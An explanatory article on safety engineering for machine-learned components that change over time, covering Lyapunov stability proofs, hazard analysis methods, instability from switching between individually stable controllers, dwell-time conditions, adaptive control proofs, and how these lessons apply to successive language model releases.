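# Safety engineering for AI components that learn and change

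## What safety engineers assume stays fixed

Safety engineers work out how a system could cause harm, design it so that it probably will not, and document the evidence for that judgment before people rely on the system. Many of their methods come from control theory, which provides mathematical proofs about how machines move and respond, and from hazard analysis, which provides systematic ways to list what could go wrong. Engineers developed both for machines whose parts behave the same way over time or wear out at a measured rate.

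Components built by machine learning, which get their behavior from data rather than a programmer's instructions, often don't fit the assumption that a system stays fixed. Developers train them further after release, some respond differently as text accumulates in their memory, and the people around them adjust to what they produce. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, state that safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system and its constraints. That knowledge can go out of date when the system changes, and how serious this is depends on which safety argument the engineer was making.

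### A car holding its speed

Cruise control illustrates the basic terms. The *plant* is the thing being controlled together with its surroundings, here the car with its engine, the road and the wind. The *controller* observes the plant and chooses actions on it. In this case, it is a small program that reads the speed and sets the throttle. The throttle changes the speed and the speed changes the next throttle setting, so the controller and plant form a *closed loop*. The *state* is the set of numbers that, together with outside influences, determines what happens next. For a very simple car, the state is just the speed.

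A settled speed is *stable* if a car that starts near that speed stays near it, and *asymptotically stable* if the car also returns to that speed after a disturbance. Feedback alone guarantees neither. For example, a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker is also a closed loop, but its feedback amplifies sound into a howl.

Let $e$ be the gap between the car's speed and the speed at which it settles, $m$ the mass, $c$ the extra drag for each unit of extra speed, and $k$ the force that the controller takes away for each unit of extra speed. Then

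$$m\,\frac{de}{dt} = -(c+k)\,e.$$

Now take the quantity $V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$, which is zero at the settled speed and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = e\,\frac{de}{dt} = -\frac{c+k}{m}\,e^2.$$

If $c+k$ is positive, $V$ falls whenever there is a gap, so the gap must close. For a 1,000 kg car with $c+k$ equal to 500 newtons per metre per second, the gap shrinks by about 63% every two seconds.

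$V$ is a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that never rises as the system moves, which proves that the system is stable. Similarly, a marble in a bowl cannot get over the rim if it starts with too little energy and cannot gain any. This is useful for safety work because one proof covers every starting point in a region, without simulating any of them. If every crash lies outside some contour of $V$ and the system starts inside it, the system cannot crash, provided the equations are right and stay right.

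### Where constancy enters each argument

The stability proof depends most explicitly on the system staying fixed. Suppose a software update changes $k$ to $-2c$. Then $c+k$ is negative, and $V$, which used to fall, now rises. With several state variables, engineers write the equations as $dx/dt = Ax$ and look for $V = x^{T}Px$ by choosing a suitable positive matrix $Q$ and solving $A^{T}P + PA = -Q$. The certificate $P$ is computed from $A$, so if $A$ changes, engineers have to check whether $P$ still holds for the new system.

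Some theorems also have constancy among their hypotheses, where it is easier to miss. A pendulum with friction loses energy except at the instant at the end of each swing when it is not moving. Because its energy does not fall at every point, the basic theorem does not show that the pendulum comes to rest. Engineers usually prove that it does by using the Krasovskii–LaSalle principle to show that the pendulum cannot stay at those points. That principle covers only systems that are periodic or *time-invariant*, meaning that they obey the same equations at every moment.

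In a robust design, the engineer assumes less about the plant and proves stability for every plant in a bounded set, without knowing which one is real. For example, a standard cruise controller that acts on both current and accumulated past error can bring a car from 25 to 30 metres per second in about five seconds, whether the car weighs 1,000 kg or 3,000 kg. In the simplest version, the real plant never changes. Stronger versions allow it to change within the set, but usually require a more cautious controller. In both, the engineer assumes that the boundary of the set stays fixed.

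Gain scheduling deals with variation that the designer knows about and can measure. An aircraft responds to its controls differently at different speeds and altitudes, so engineers tune the controller separately for many flight conditions and store the settings (the "gains") in a table that the controller uses in flight. Conditions can vary freely within the range the table covers, but the method assumes that the relationship between the measured condition and the aircraft's dynamics stays fixed. Ice on the wing can change the dynamics without changing speed or altitude, making the stored settings wrong.

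Methods of hazard analysis differ in what they hold constant. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event, such as "the car does not slow when the driver brakes", and works down through AND and OR gates to the combinations of component failures that would produce it. *Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the components instead. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail and traces what each failure would do to the rest of the system. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency gave up quantitative risk analysis because one early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

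When analysts quantify reliability, they commonly give each component a single constant failure rate $\lambda$, in failures per hour. PTC's *Constant Failure Rate*, a page from a software vendor's manual, shows how this simplifies the calculation. The chance of a component surviving to time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and if any one failure brings the system down, the system's failure rate is the sum of the component rates. PTC notes that reliability can be computed without a constant rate, but most standard failure data come as that one number.

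The same failure rate is used to estimate how likely a safety device is to work when needed. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* gives the usual formula for a single component with undetected dangerous failures. The average probability of failure on demand is $\lambda\tau/2$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate and $\tau$ is the mission time. The chance that the device has already failed grows from zero to about $\lambda\tau$ over the mission, so on average it is about half that. With one dangerous failure per million hours and a mission of one year (8,760 hours), the average probability is about 0.0044. If an update in March makes the component ten times as likely to fail, this figure is wrong from March onward, and the error would not show up in the calculation.

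For learned software, even the idea of a failure rate is a problem. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that analysts who study components separately and then combine the results must assume that each component operates independently, acts the same alone as it does in the whole, and is not subject to feedback loops. Analysts who want probabilities must also assume that failures are random, which Leveson and Thomas say is not true of software or humans. A model that misreads a faded road sign has not broken the way a valve breaks, and it may well misread the same image again tomorrow.

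Leveson and Thomas offer *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) as a replacement, because accidents can happen when no component has failed. The analyst names the losses and hazards, then draws the system as a hierarchy of feedback loops, called the *control structure*. Next, the analyst identifies which control actions would be unsafe and when, and looks for scenarios that could lead to them. Every controller, human or machine, has a way of choosing actions and a *process model*, its stored representation of what it controls. On the Mars Polar Lander, sensors in the legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded. The process model changed to "landed", and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

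STPA needs no failure rates, but it works only if its diagram of the system keeps matching the real organization and machinery. Leveson and Thomas illustrate how that match can be lost with the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The design of TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment aboard airliners, depended on pilots following its advice when a ground controller told them something different, and on airlines training them to do so. Two controllers were also supposed to be on duty. By the time of the collision, a correct analysis of that design would no longer have described the system in operation. The Swiss control centre had for some time been running with only one controller at night. The airline had long not been giving the training, and apparently nobody was checking that it did. Maintenance work had also switched off the controller's audible conflict alert without his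 knowledge.

### Drift that somebody specified

Classical engineering can also handle things that change, and doing so is a large part of what feedback is for. The centrifugal governor on Watt's steam engine kept the speed nearly constant as the load varied. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made telephone amplifiers insensitive to drift in their vacuum tubes by feeding part of the output back to oppose the input. If the tubes amplify by a factor $G$ and a fraction $\beta$ of the output returns, the whole circuit amplifies by $G/(1+G\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $G = 10{,}000$, that is about 99. If the tubes decay until $G$ is only 5,000, it falls to about 98, and the caller hears almost no difference.

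The calculation works because Black knew that tube gain would drift, and the exact gain hardly mattered as long as it stayed large. Similarly, an engineer knows that brake pads get thinner, roughly how fast they wear for a given use, and how to measure their thickness. The design can therefore allow for worn pads, and mechanics can replace them on a schedule before they reach the limit. This is *known drift*, and a safety argument can account for it by treating wear as another variable.

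Adaptive control goes a step further by having the controller adjust its own parameters from measurements while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces its origins to autopilots for high-performance aircraft, where a controller with constant gains might work only in a small range of flight conditions. The paper lists aging, environmental change and anomalies among the reasons why an engineer never fully knows the system being controlled. Engineers in the field therefore assume that the equations describing the system keep a known form, and treat only certain numbers in them as unknown. Those numbers may change by an unexpected amount, but the form of the equations is assumed to stay fixed.

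*Unspecified change* has no such description. For example, there is no wear curve for a fine-tuned model, which is a trained model that has been trained further. The person who fine-tunes it can list exactly which internal numbers (weights) moved and by how much, but generally has no useful bound on how the output will change for an untested input. Mathematical certification helps only a little. The National Academies note that current methods certify robustness to narrow classes of input disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so engineers must rely mostly on testing.

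Whether a change is bounded or arbitrary depends partly on engineering effort. A hard limit on the throttle turns an arbitrary change in a learned cruise controller into a bounded one, at least in its effect on engine force. But someone has to build the limit and show that it is enough.

### Three places where change gets in

**The controller.** Training and fine-tuning change a model's weights. *In-context adaptation* changes its behavior through its input or stored memory while the weights stay fixed, so checking that the weights file is unchanged will not detect it. After either kind of change, the equations in the stability proof may no longer describe the control loop, and an FMEA entry for "the planning module" may list the failure modes of an earlier version. In an STPA control diagram, the controller's box stays the same even though its rule for choosing actions has changed. Analysts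 using STPA have some warning of this because its standard diagram of causes includes faulty modification or adaptation of the control algorithm. *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's book on the approach, also devotes a step of the method to how controls degrade over time.

**The plant.** People respond to the systems around them. Leveson and Thomas observe that operators change their behavior over time and come to use automation in ways its designers did not intend. They also describe a flight simulator in Graz, Austria, with the same certified rudder pedals as the real aircraft. The pedals kept breaking only in the simulator, because its software left out the small dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft comes to a stop, so they braked longer and harder than necessary. Testing the pedals by themselves would not have revealed this problem.

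Learned components can also change the plant. If a model's decisions influence which records people collect, and developers then fit its successor to those records, the model has partly shaped the plant in the next round. This breaks the engineer's assumption that the plant will stay within a set, or follow a schedule, fixed in advance. The process model can become wrong as the plant changes, because it describes how people behaved before the controller was introduced.

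Test evidence describes how a particular version of a component performed on a particular mix of situations. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability were one in a thousand or more, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.0497$), so the engineer has fair grounds for believing that the probability is lower. When the developer replaces the model with a new version under the same name, the new version has no trials of its own. Some of the old evidence may well apply to it, but the engineer needs separate support for that claim.

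The situations a learned component meets can change even when its version stays the same. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, define expected performance by what the engineer anticipates, which is that the component will do at least as well in operation as it did in validation. In their example of a lane-keeping system, roadworks can be enough to defeat that expectation. If the training data never included removed lane markings, the system may locate the old lines quite accurately and steer by them.

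Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems to the Systems Engineering Lifecycle*, warn that high accuracy on a test set can create overconfidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble the data already seen. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital that serves veterans or rural patients. Conditions that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises.

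An obvious remedy is to freeze the model's weights. This may be the right choice for a narrow task in a controlled setting, but the plant can still change. The National Academies also argue that freezing is not an option in what they call open worlds, such as public roads, where new kinds of vehicle and object keep appearing. A system there has to detect what is new, and its developers have to collect data on it, retrain the perception software and modify the control software to match. The National Academies treat this continual improvement as a requirement, so the safety argument for such a system has to remain valid as the system is updated.

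## Why a series of safe controllers can be unsafe

Testing every version of a component before installing it does not guarantee that the system will remain stable as developers keep updating it. Even if they prove that each version would keep the closed loop stable if it stayed in place forever, the sequence of versions can still be unstable.

### Two stable loops that fail together

Take a plant whose state is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$, such as the levels in two tanks, each measured as a deviation from its target. The plant itself never changes. An engineer has two controllers for it, and at each time step the state is multiplied by $A_1$ or $A_2$, depending on which controller is running:

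$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first controller takes any state $(x, y)$ to $(2y, 0)$ and then to $(0, 0)$. The second takes it to $(0, 2x)$ and then to $(0, 0)$. Either controller alone brings both tanks exactly to target in two steps.

Now alternate them at every step, beginning with the first controller and the state $(0, 1)$:

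$$(0,1) \to (2,0) \to (0,4) \to (8,0) \to (0,16) \to \dots$$

The deviation quadruples every two steps, and after twenty steps it is over a million. If the engineer instead holds each controller for two steps, the state goes from $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and stays there.

Each controller doubles one of the deviations and moves it to the other tank, and would remove it on the next step if it stayed active. If the system switches after one step, the next controller doubles the enlarged deviation again. A test could easily miss this, because with the same alternation but a start at $(1, 0)$, the first controller brings the state to zero immediately.

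*Polynomial Norms* (2017) uses this pair of matrices to show that switching between stable systems can be unstable. A single linear system is stable if its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, which sets its long-run growth factor per step, is below 1 in absolute value. That eigenvalue is zero for both matrices, so each is stable on its own. For a set of matrices, the equivalent measure is the *joint spectral radius*, the largest long-run growth factor per step that any ordering can produce. For this pair it is at least 2.

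No algorithm can decide in every case whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1, even for two matrices. According to *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025), a system can be stable under every periodic schedule but not under arbitrary switching, so checking all the periodic schedules would not settle the matter either.

### Freezing a system that keeps moving

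The same thing can happen when a system changes smoothly. In *frozen-time analysis*, an engineer takes the equations as they stand at one instant, treats them as permanent and checks whether that frozen system is stable, then repeats this for other instants. A set of lecture notes, *Linear Periodic Systems*, gives a standard example of a system $dx/dt = A(t)x$ that passes every such check and still blows up:

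$$A(t) = \begin{bmatrix} -1 + \tfrac{3}{2}\cos^2 t & 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\cos t \sin t \\ -1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\sin t \cos t & -1 + \tfrac{3}{2}\sin^2 t \end{bmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $(-1 \pm i\sqrt{7})/4$ at every moment. Their real part is $-1/4$, so if the matrix were frozen at any moment, deviations would eventually decay like $e^{-t/4}$. But substitution shows that the equation with the time-varying matrix has the solution $(-\cos t, \sin t)\,e^{t/2}$, which grows about 23-fold every $2\pi$ units of time.

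Josić and Rosenbaum, in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, explain why the changing system is unstable even though each frozen system is stable. The state of each frozen system spirals inward along a squashed path, so on some stretches it moves away from the target before coming closer. $A(t)$ is a single fixed matrix that rotates at a steady speed, and the rotation keeps the state always on an outward stretch. In coordinates that rotate with the matrix, the equations are constant and unstable, with a growth rate of 1/2.

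Josić and Rosenbaum's formula gives instability for this matrix only when it rotates at between about 0.29 and 1.71 radians per unit of time, so slower and faster rotation are both harmless. Frozen-time analysis can also wrongly predict instability. Josić and Rosenbaum describe a system, due to Wu, that is unstable when frozen at any instant but stable when it varies over time.

### Three ways to make a sequence safe

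One repair is to find a *common Lyapunov function*, a single $V$ that falls whichever version is running. For linear systems in continuous time, engineers look for one positive matrix $P$ such that

$$A_i^{T}P + PA_i < 0 \quad \text{for every version } i,$$

where "$< 0$" means that the matrix is negative definite. $V = x^TPx$ then falls at every moment, so neither the order of the versions nor the timing of the switches matters. This is attractive for a system that will go on changing, because a new version only has to pass the same test with the same $P$.

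Neither example above has a common Lyapunov function, since $V$ would have to fall while the state grew. When one does exist, it may be hard to find. For linear systems that move in steps, *Polynomial Norms* shows that a finite set of versions is stable under every ordering if and only if a single measure of distance from the target, built from a polynomial, shrinks under all of them. In one example with two matrices, a computer search failed with polynomials of degree 2 and 4 and succeeded with degree 6. There is no upper limit on the required degree that depends only on the number and size of the matrices.

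A common function can also be too conservative. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) studies a mobile robot with several verified backup controllers. It reports that requiring one function to cover all conditions forces worst-case estimates, which make the region where the robot is safe look smaller than it is. As alternatives, it suggests using a separate function for each controller and either showing that the active function's value falls from one switch to the next or requiring a minimum time between switches.

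The minimum wait is a *dwell time*. Suppose that under every version, the state at time $t$ after a switch is at most $c\,e^{-\lambda t}$ times as large as it was at the switch. The number $c$ allows for temporary growth, and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. By the end of a hold of length $\tau$, the state has been multiplied by at most $c\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$, which is less than 1 if

$$\tau > \frac{\ln c}{\lambda}.$$

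If every hold is at least that long, the system ends each one closer to the target than it began, and so it converges. For the frozen versions of the rotating matrix, $c$ is $\sqrt{7}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4, so a system that switches between them in any order is stable if it holds each for 4 units of time.

Some holds can be short if switching is slow on average. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that linear systems remain stable under this condition. They allow at most $N_0 + T/\tau_D$ switches in any period of length $T$, where $\tau_D$ is the average wait between switches and $N_0$ allows occasional bursts. The required average may be longer than the required fixed wait, though. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a bound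 that works as a fixed wait doesn't work as an average.

For changes without jumps, Desoer (1969), in *Slowly varying system ẋ = A(t)x*, gives explicit limits on the speed of change, building on an earlier result by Rosenbrock. Gao, Liberzon and colleagues (2018), in *Unified stability criteria for slowly time-varying and switched linear systems*, state the theorem as follows. If $A(t)$ is bounded and every frozen version decays at least as fast as $c\,e^{-\lambda s}$, with the same $c$ and $\lambda$ throughout, the moving system is stable as long as

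$$\left\lVert \frac{dA}{dt} \right\rVert \le \frac{4\lambda^2}{3c^4}.$$

This bound can be very strict. The rotating matrix changes at a rate of 1.5. The bound permits only about 0.0017, but steady rotation doesn't become dangerous until about 0.44, some 260 times higher. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the theorem must cover every pattern of change, not just rotation, but an engineer who relied on it here would have to make changes much more slowly than necessary.

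A single limit can also cover both sudden jumps and smooth drift. Gao and colleagues add up all the changes in $A$ over a period and prove stability if the total grows slowly enough with the length of the period. A few large updates and many small ones can therefore add up to the same total. They also cite work by Zhai and colleagues showing that the system can remain stable when some versions are unstable, provided that those versions run for a small enough share of the time and switching is slow on average.

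Designers can sometimes make a system vary slowly on purpose. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, simulated an X-15 rocket plane climbing from 50,000 to 100,000 feet, with controllers tuned at 44 combinations of speed and altitude. The aircraft's own dynamics changed a great deal along the way. The authors chose similar target behaviour at all these points, so the closed loop changed much less than the aircraft did. They could then use $V = x^TP(t)x$ with a $P$ that moves, because

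$$\frac{dV}{dt} = x^T\!\left(-Q + \frac{dP}{dt}\right)x$$

stays negative as long as $P$ changes more slowly than $Q$ makes the energy fall.

### Designing the next controller from the last one's data

So far the versions have come from a known set, but in practice engineers often design each controller using what they learned from running the previous one. They fit a model of the plant to data recorded under the current controller, design a better controller for that model, install it and repeat the process. This method, called *iterative identification and redesign*, relies on the model staying accurate under the new controller, which did not produce the data.

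Suppose an engineer models a heater as $dy/dt = -y + u$, where $y$ is the temperature error and $u$ is the control signal. The controller is $u = -ky$, so in the model the error decays at a rate of $1 + k$ per second. In the real heater, the valve and the sensor each add a lag of a hundredth of a second. With $k = 1$, the real error decays at a rate of 2.04 per second and the model predicts 2.00, so the model appears to fit very well.

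In the model, a larger $k$ is always better, so the engineer installs $k = 250$. But the real loop is unstable for any $k$ above about 204. At 250 the temperature signal swings about 17 times a second, and the swings grow roughly 70-fold every second until something saturates or breaks. The model was quite accurate for gentle controllers, under which the lags hardly mattered, and the data contained almost no sign of the lags.

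Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, treats this as a general problem. A model identified from a plant's behaviour is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so an adaptive algorithm may propose a new controller that makes the system unstable. He lists this with better-known failures, such as the MIT rule, bursting and Rohrs' counterexample, as a reason why practitioners are right to distrust adaptive control. Developers who retrain a model on records that its predecessor helped to create have a related problem.

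Limiting the size of each change lets the engineer see trouble while the loop is still stable. At $k = 100$ the real heater still settles, but it rings about 12 times a second, which the model does not predict. The engineer can then refit the model, find the lags and keep $k$ well below 204. Each setting also has to run long enough for the old transients to die away and for the new data to show the discrepancy.

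A fixed limit on step size isn't enough, however. The engineer could safely add 200 to $k = 1$, but adding 5 to $k = 200$ is too much. The permitted step has to depend on the remaining stability margin, which the engineer has to estimate with the same imperfect model.

*Multiple-model adaptive control* automates the choice. The designer prepares several candidate models, each with its own controller, and a supervisor runs the controller whose model has recently predicted the sensor readings best. If two candidates score about equally well, noise can keep reversing their order, and the supervisor may switch rapidly between their controllers, like the engineer with the two tanks.

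Hespanha and Morse prevent this with *hysteresis*. The supervisor adds up each model's squared prediction errors, gradually discounting old ones, and switches only if the current model's total is at least $1 + h$ times that of the best alternative. With $m$ candidates and a discount rate $r$, this guarantees an average wait of at least $\ln(1+h)/(rm)$ between switches. Doubling the number of candidates halves the guaranteed wait if $h$ and $r$ stay fixed. They prove that all signals stay bounded, even with noise, if the ratio of $r$ to $\ln(1+h)$ is suitable.

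Their proof assumes that the real plant is linear, does not change and matches one of the candidates. If none matches, the supervisor can make the same mistake as the engineer with the heater. While $k = 1$ is running, the simple heater model predicts well, so the supervisor may select it. If the designer has paired that model with $k = 250$, the supervisor then installs an unstable controller. The model's prediction errors will soon become large, but the plant must withstand the unstable controller until the supervisor switches again, and hysteresis delays that switch. Minimum waits are also risky. Hespanha and Morse warn that if a nonlinear plant has to keep a bad controller for a fixed time, its state can grow without limit before the wait is over.

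### What carries over to model releases

The basic lesson also applies to releases of language models. Testing version A and version B separately doesn't test the change from A to B. For example, an assistant might keep notes for later use. Version A writes down guesses, but checks its notes before acting on them. Version B writes down only what it has checked, so it acts on its notes directly. Each version is safe with its own notes, but after an update from A to B, the assistant acts on the unchecked guesses in A's notes.

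To catch this, testers would have to start the new version from the conditions the old one leaves behind, including its notes, unfinished tasks and users' habits. They would have to test rollbacks the same way, because a rollback is also a switch, and an earlier version that used to be safe may not be safe in the conditions its successor leaves.

The formulas require a defined state, a way to measure its distance from safety, and known values of $c$ and $\lambda$. Engineers can often obtain these for a robot arm with a learned controller, but not for a language model with millions of users. The language model's state would have to include saved files, code that earlier versions wrote, and users' expectations, and no reliable equations describe how these change. Some of this state may not decay at all. For example, Version A's guesses stay in the notes until someone deletes them, so no waiting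 period would make the update safe.

Spacing out releases is still sensible, because it gives developers time to notice problems and tell which update caused them. Small updates may help for the same reason, although "small" has to describe the change in behaviour rather than the change in weights. But neither practice comes with a proof that a particular interval or step size is enough.

The nearest counterpart to a common Lyapunov function is probably a limit outside the model that holds for every version. For example, a company might stop its purchasing assistant from spending more than $100 a day. This needs no decay rate, but the payment system has to keep the running total. If each version keeps its own total, two versions that both stay within the limit can together spend $200 on the day of an update.

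## How adaptive control proves that a self-adjusting controller is stable

An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, so engineers cannot wait for the system to settle between changes. They can still prove that some of these controllers are stable by treating the settings as part of the system's state and showing that the plant and the settings together stay within bounds.

### Estimating and controlling at once

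An adaptive control system typically has three parts. The *identifier* compares the plant's measured response with a prediction and updates its estimates of the unknown numbers. The *control-law calculation* turns those estimates into controller settings. The *controller* uses the settings to act on the plant.

*Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two designs. An *indirect* scheme estimates a model of the plant and redesigns the controller to suit it. A *direct* scheme adjusts the controller's settings without first estimating a model. If a car starts towing a trailer, an indirect cruise controller would estimate the new mass and calculate a throttle gain from it. A direct one would change the gain in response to the speed error and might never estimate the mass.

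Most schemes rely on *certainty equivalence*, which means using the current estimates as if they were true. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that this is hard to analyze because the control signal depends on the estimates, and the estimates depend on the control signal's earlier effects, which makes the loop nonlinear even if the plant is linear. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for a stable controller first and the best one later.

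The best-known approach is *model reference adaptive control*. The designer specifies a reference model, a simple stable system that responds to commands in the desired way, and the controller adjusts itself until the plant behaves like the model. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) simulate a joint whose damping suddenly drops to a hundredth of its former value. The adaptive controller's settings then change rapidly, and the joint keeps following commands.

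### One complete proof

The simplest case has a single state $x$, which the controller should bring to zero:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma x^2.$$

The engineer doesn't know the constant $a$. If $a$ is positive, $x$ grows without control. With the controller running, $dx/dt = (a-k)x$, so any fixed $k$ above $a$ would drive $x$ to zero. The third equation is the *adaptation law*, which raises $k$ while $x$ is not zero. The positive number $\gamma$, the *adaptation gain*, sets how fast $k$ rises. This scheme is direct because it doesn't estimate $a$.

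For the proof, pick any $m > 0$ and let $k^* = a + m$, a gain that would certainly have worked. The controller never uses $k^*$. Now take

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}.$$

Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = x\frac{dx}{dt} + \frac{(k-k^*)}{\gamma}\frac{dk}{dt} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-a-m)x^2 = -mx^2.$$

$V$ never rises, so neither $x$ nor $k$ can grow without limit. $V$ also can't fall below zero, so the total area under $x^2$ is at most $V(0)/m$. Because $x$ and $k$ are bounded, $x$ can only change at a limited rate. If $x$ kept returning to some fixed nonzero size, the area would therefore be infinite, so $x$ must go to zero. The gain $k$ only rises and is bounded, so it settles at some value.

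The proof works because the unknown $a$ appears twice in $dV/dt$ with opposite signs and cancels. We choose $\gamma x^2$ as the adaptation law to get this cancellation. The proof covers every constant $a$, because each value has its own $V$ and the same controller makes every $V$ decrease. *Learning to Adapt* (2026), a paper on control with uncertain parameters, warns about fixed certificates, which do not cover every $a$.

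The general theorem has the same structure. Annaswamy and Fradkov define $e$ as the gap between the plant's state and the reference model's. They give a $V$ that adds $e^TPe$ to the weighted squares of the parameter errors, and an adaptation law that makes $dV/dt = -e^TQe$.

### Bounded signals can still destroy the plant

The theorem guarantees that $x$ has a limit without saying that the limit is acceptable. In this example the peak can be calculated exactly. Dividing the equation for $x$ by the one for $k$ gives $d(x^2)/dk = 2(a-k)/\gamma$, so if $k$ starts at zero,

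$$x^2 = x(0)^2 + \frac{2ak - k^2}{\gamma}.$$

The value of $x^2$ peaks at $x(0)^2 + a^2/\gamma$, when $k$ reaches $a$. With $a = 3$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $x(0) = 1$, $x$ grows to about 30 before the gain is large enough to stop the growth. If time is in seconds, this takes about 1.4 seconds.

Anderson makes this point about a motor, whose signals can be proved to stay bounded and still get large enough to wreck it. Limits on the controller's strength can also invalidate the proof. In the example, $u$ has to reach about 117. If the actuator can supply only 60, no controller using it can bring $x$ back once $x$ passes 20, because the plant's own growth, $3x$, then exceeds 60. More generally, Annaswamy and Fradkov report that when the control signal is limited, researchers have proved boundedness from every starting state only for plants that are stable without control. For other plants, the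 guarantee covers only a limited region.

A larger $\gamma$ lowers the peak, to only about 3.2 when $\gamma = 1$. But a real plant has lags, like the heater whose gain could not safely go above 204, and a controller that raises its gain quickly can overshoot into settings that are safe in the simple equations but not in the real plant. Vernade and colleagues note that rigorous proofs for digital controllers typically need small adaptation gains or other modifications to the law.

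An engineer can also put the safety limit into $V$. One method that Annaswamy and Fradkov describe replaces the $x^2$ term with a logarithm that becomes infinite at the limit. For a limit $L$, the example's adaptation law becomes $dk/dt = \gamma x^2/(L^2 - x^2)$, and the same kind of proof shows that $x$ never reaches $L$. With $L = 10$ and the other numbers unchanged, however, $x$ gets closer to 10 than any sensor could measure. The guarantee holds for the equations, but an engineer would still want a faster adaptation law or a wide margin.

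*Planning to Learn* (2026), a paper on fast computation for robust adaptive control, describes related methods called adaptive *control barrier functions*. These keep the state inside a safe set despite unknown parameters, but according to the paper, they can be hard to construct.

### What the designer has to know already

**The structure of the plant.** The example assumes that the plant is exactly $dx/dt = ax + u$. Theorems for larger systems usually need a *matching condition*, meaning that some fixed controller setting, even an unknown one, would make the plant behave exactly like the reference model. If no such setting exists, there is no $k^*$ and the proof cannot start. When the controller can measure only the plant's output, the standard theorems also require knowing the number of state variables and roughly how many steps of integration separate the control signal from the output.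 Another condition is "stable zeros", meaning that any motion hidden from the output dies away by itself while the controller holds the output on target.

**The sign of the control gain.** Suppose someone wires the actuator backwards, so that the plant is $dx/dt = ax - u$. Then $dx/dt = (a+k)x$, and raising $k$ makes $x$ grow faster, which raises $k$ further. With the same numbers as before, $x$ becomes infinite in about 1.4 seconds. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Nussbaum with a method that works when the sign is unknown, but say that such extensions can reduce robustness or increase computing time.

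**Parameters that are constant or slow.** If $a$ changes, so does $k^*$, and the calculation gains a term:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -mx^2 - \frac{(k-k^*)}{\gamma}\frac{da}{dt}.$$

The new term can make $V$ rise. If $a$ increases at a steady rate $r$, the gain can keep up only if $\gamma x^2$ averages $r$, so $x$ can no longer go to zero. At $\gamma = 0.01$ and $r = 0.01$ per second, $x^2$ averages 1 while $a$ is increasing.

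A sudden change in $a$ is worse. In the example, $k$ settles at about 6. If $a$ then jumps from 3 to 10, the loop becomes unstable again, but the controller barely changes $k$ while $x$ is small because the adaptation law depends on $x^2$. As a result, $x$ peaks at about 40, however close to zero it was when $a$ jumped. The theorem applies again after the jump, so $x$ returns to zero if the plant survives the peak.

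### Good control with wrong parameters

The controller stops adjusting when $x$ reaches zero, whether or not it has learned anything accurate, so the final gain of 6 is not an estimate of $a$, which is 3. The final gain also depends on where the plant starts. The same plant started at $x(0) = 30$ ends with a gain of about 7.2.

Adaptive controllers commonly perform well even when their parameter estimates are wrong. When a car holds a steady speed on a flat road, its motion can be used to estimate the force needed to overcome drag, but not the car's mass. A controller with the wrong mass can therefore hold that speed perfectly, then apply far too much or too little force at the first hill.

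To learn the parameters, the controller needs signals that vary enough. Let $\phi$ be the list of measured signals that multiply the unknown parameters. It is *persistently exciting* if there are fixed positive numbers $T$ and $\alpha$ such that

$$\int_t^{t+T} \phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^T\,d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I \quad \text{for every } t \ge t_0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In every window of length $T$, each combination of the signals must be active by at least a set amount.

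Suppose the output is $\theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2$, with true parameters 2 and 3. If both signals are always 1, the output is always 5, and the wrong parameters 4 and 1 fit just as well. The condition fails because $\phi_1 - \phi_2$ is always zero. If the signals instead alternate, with one at 1 while the other is 0, each output equals one of the parameters, so the data determine both. In the scalar example $\phi$ is $x$, so successful control removes the excitation that learning needs.

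Annaswamy and Fradkov consider it an advantage that the controller can be safe before it has learned the parameters. This also means that good performance is weak evidence of an accurate internal model. They add that when excitation is missing and disturbances are present, the tracking error can suddenly become large after a quiet period.

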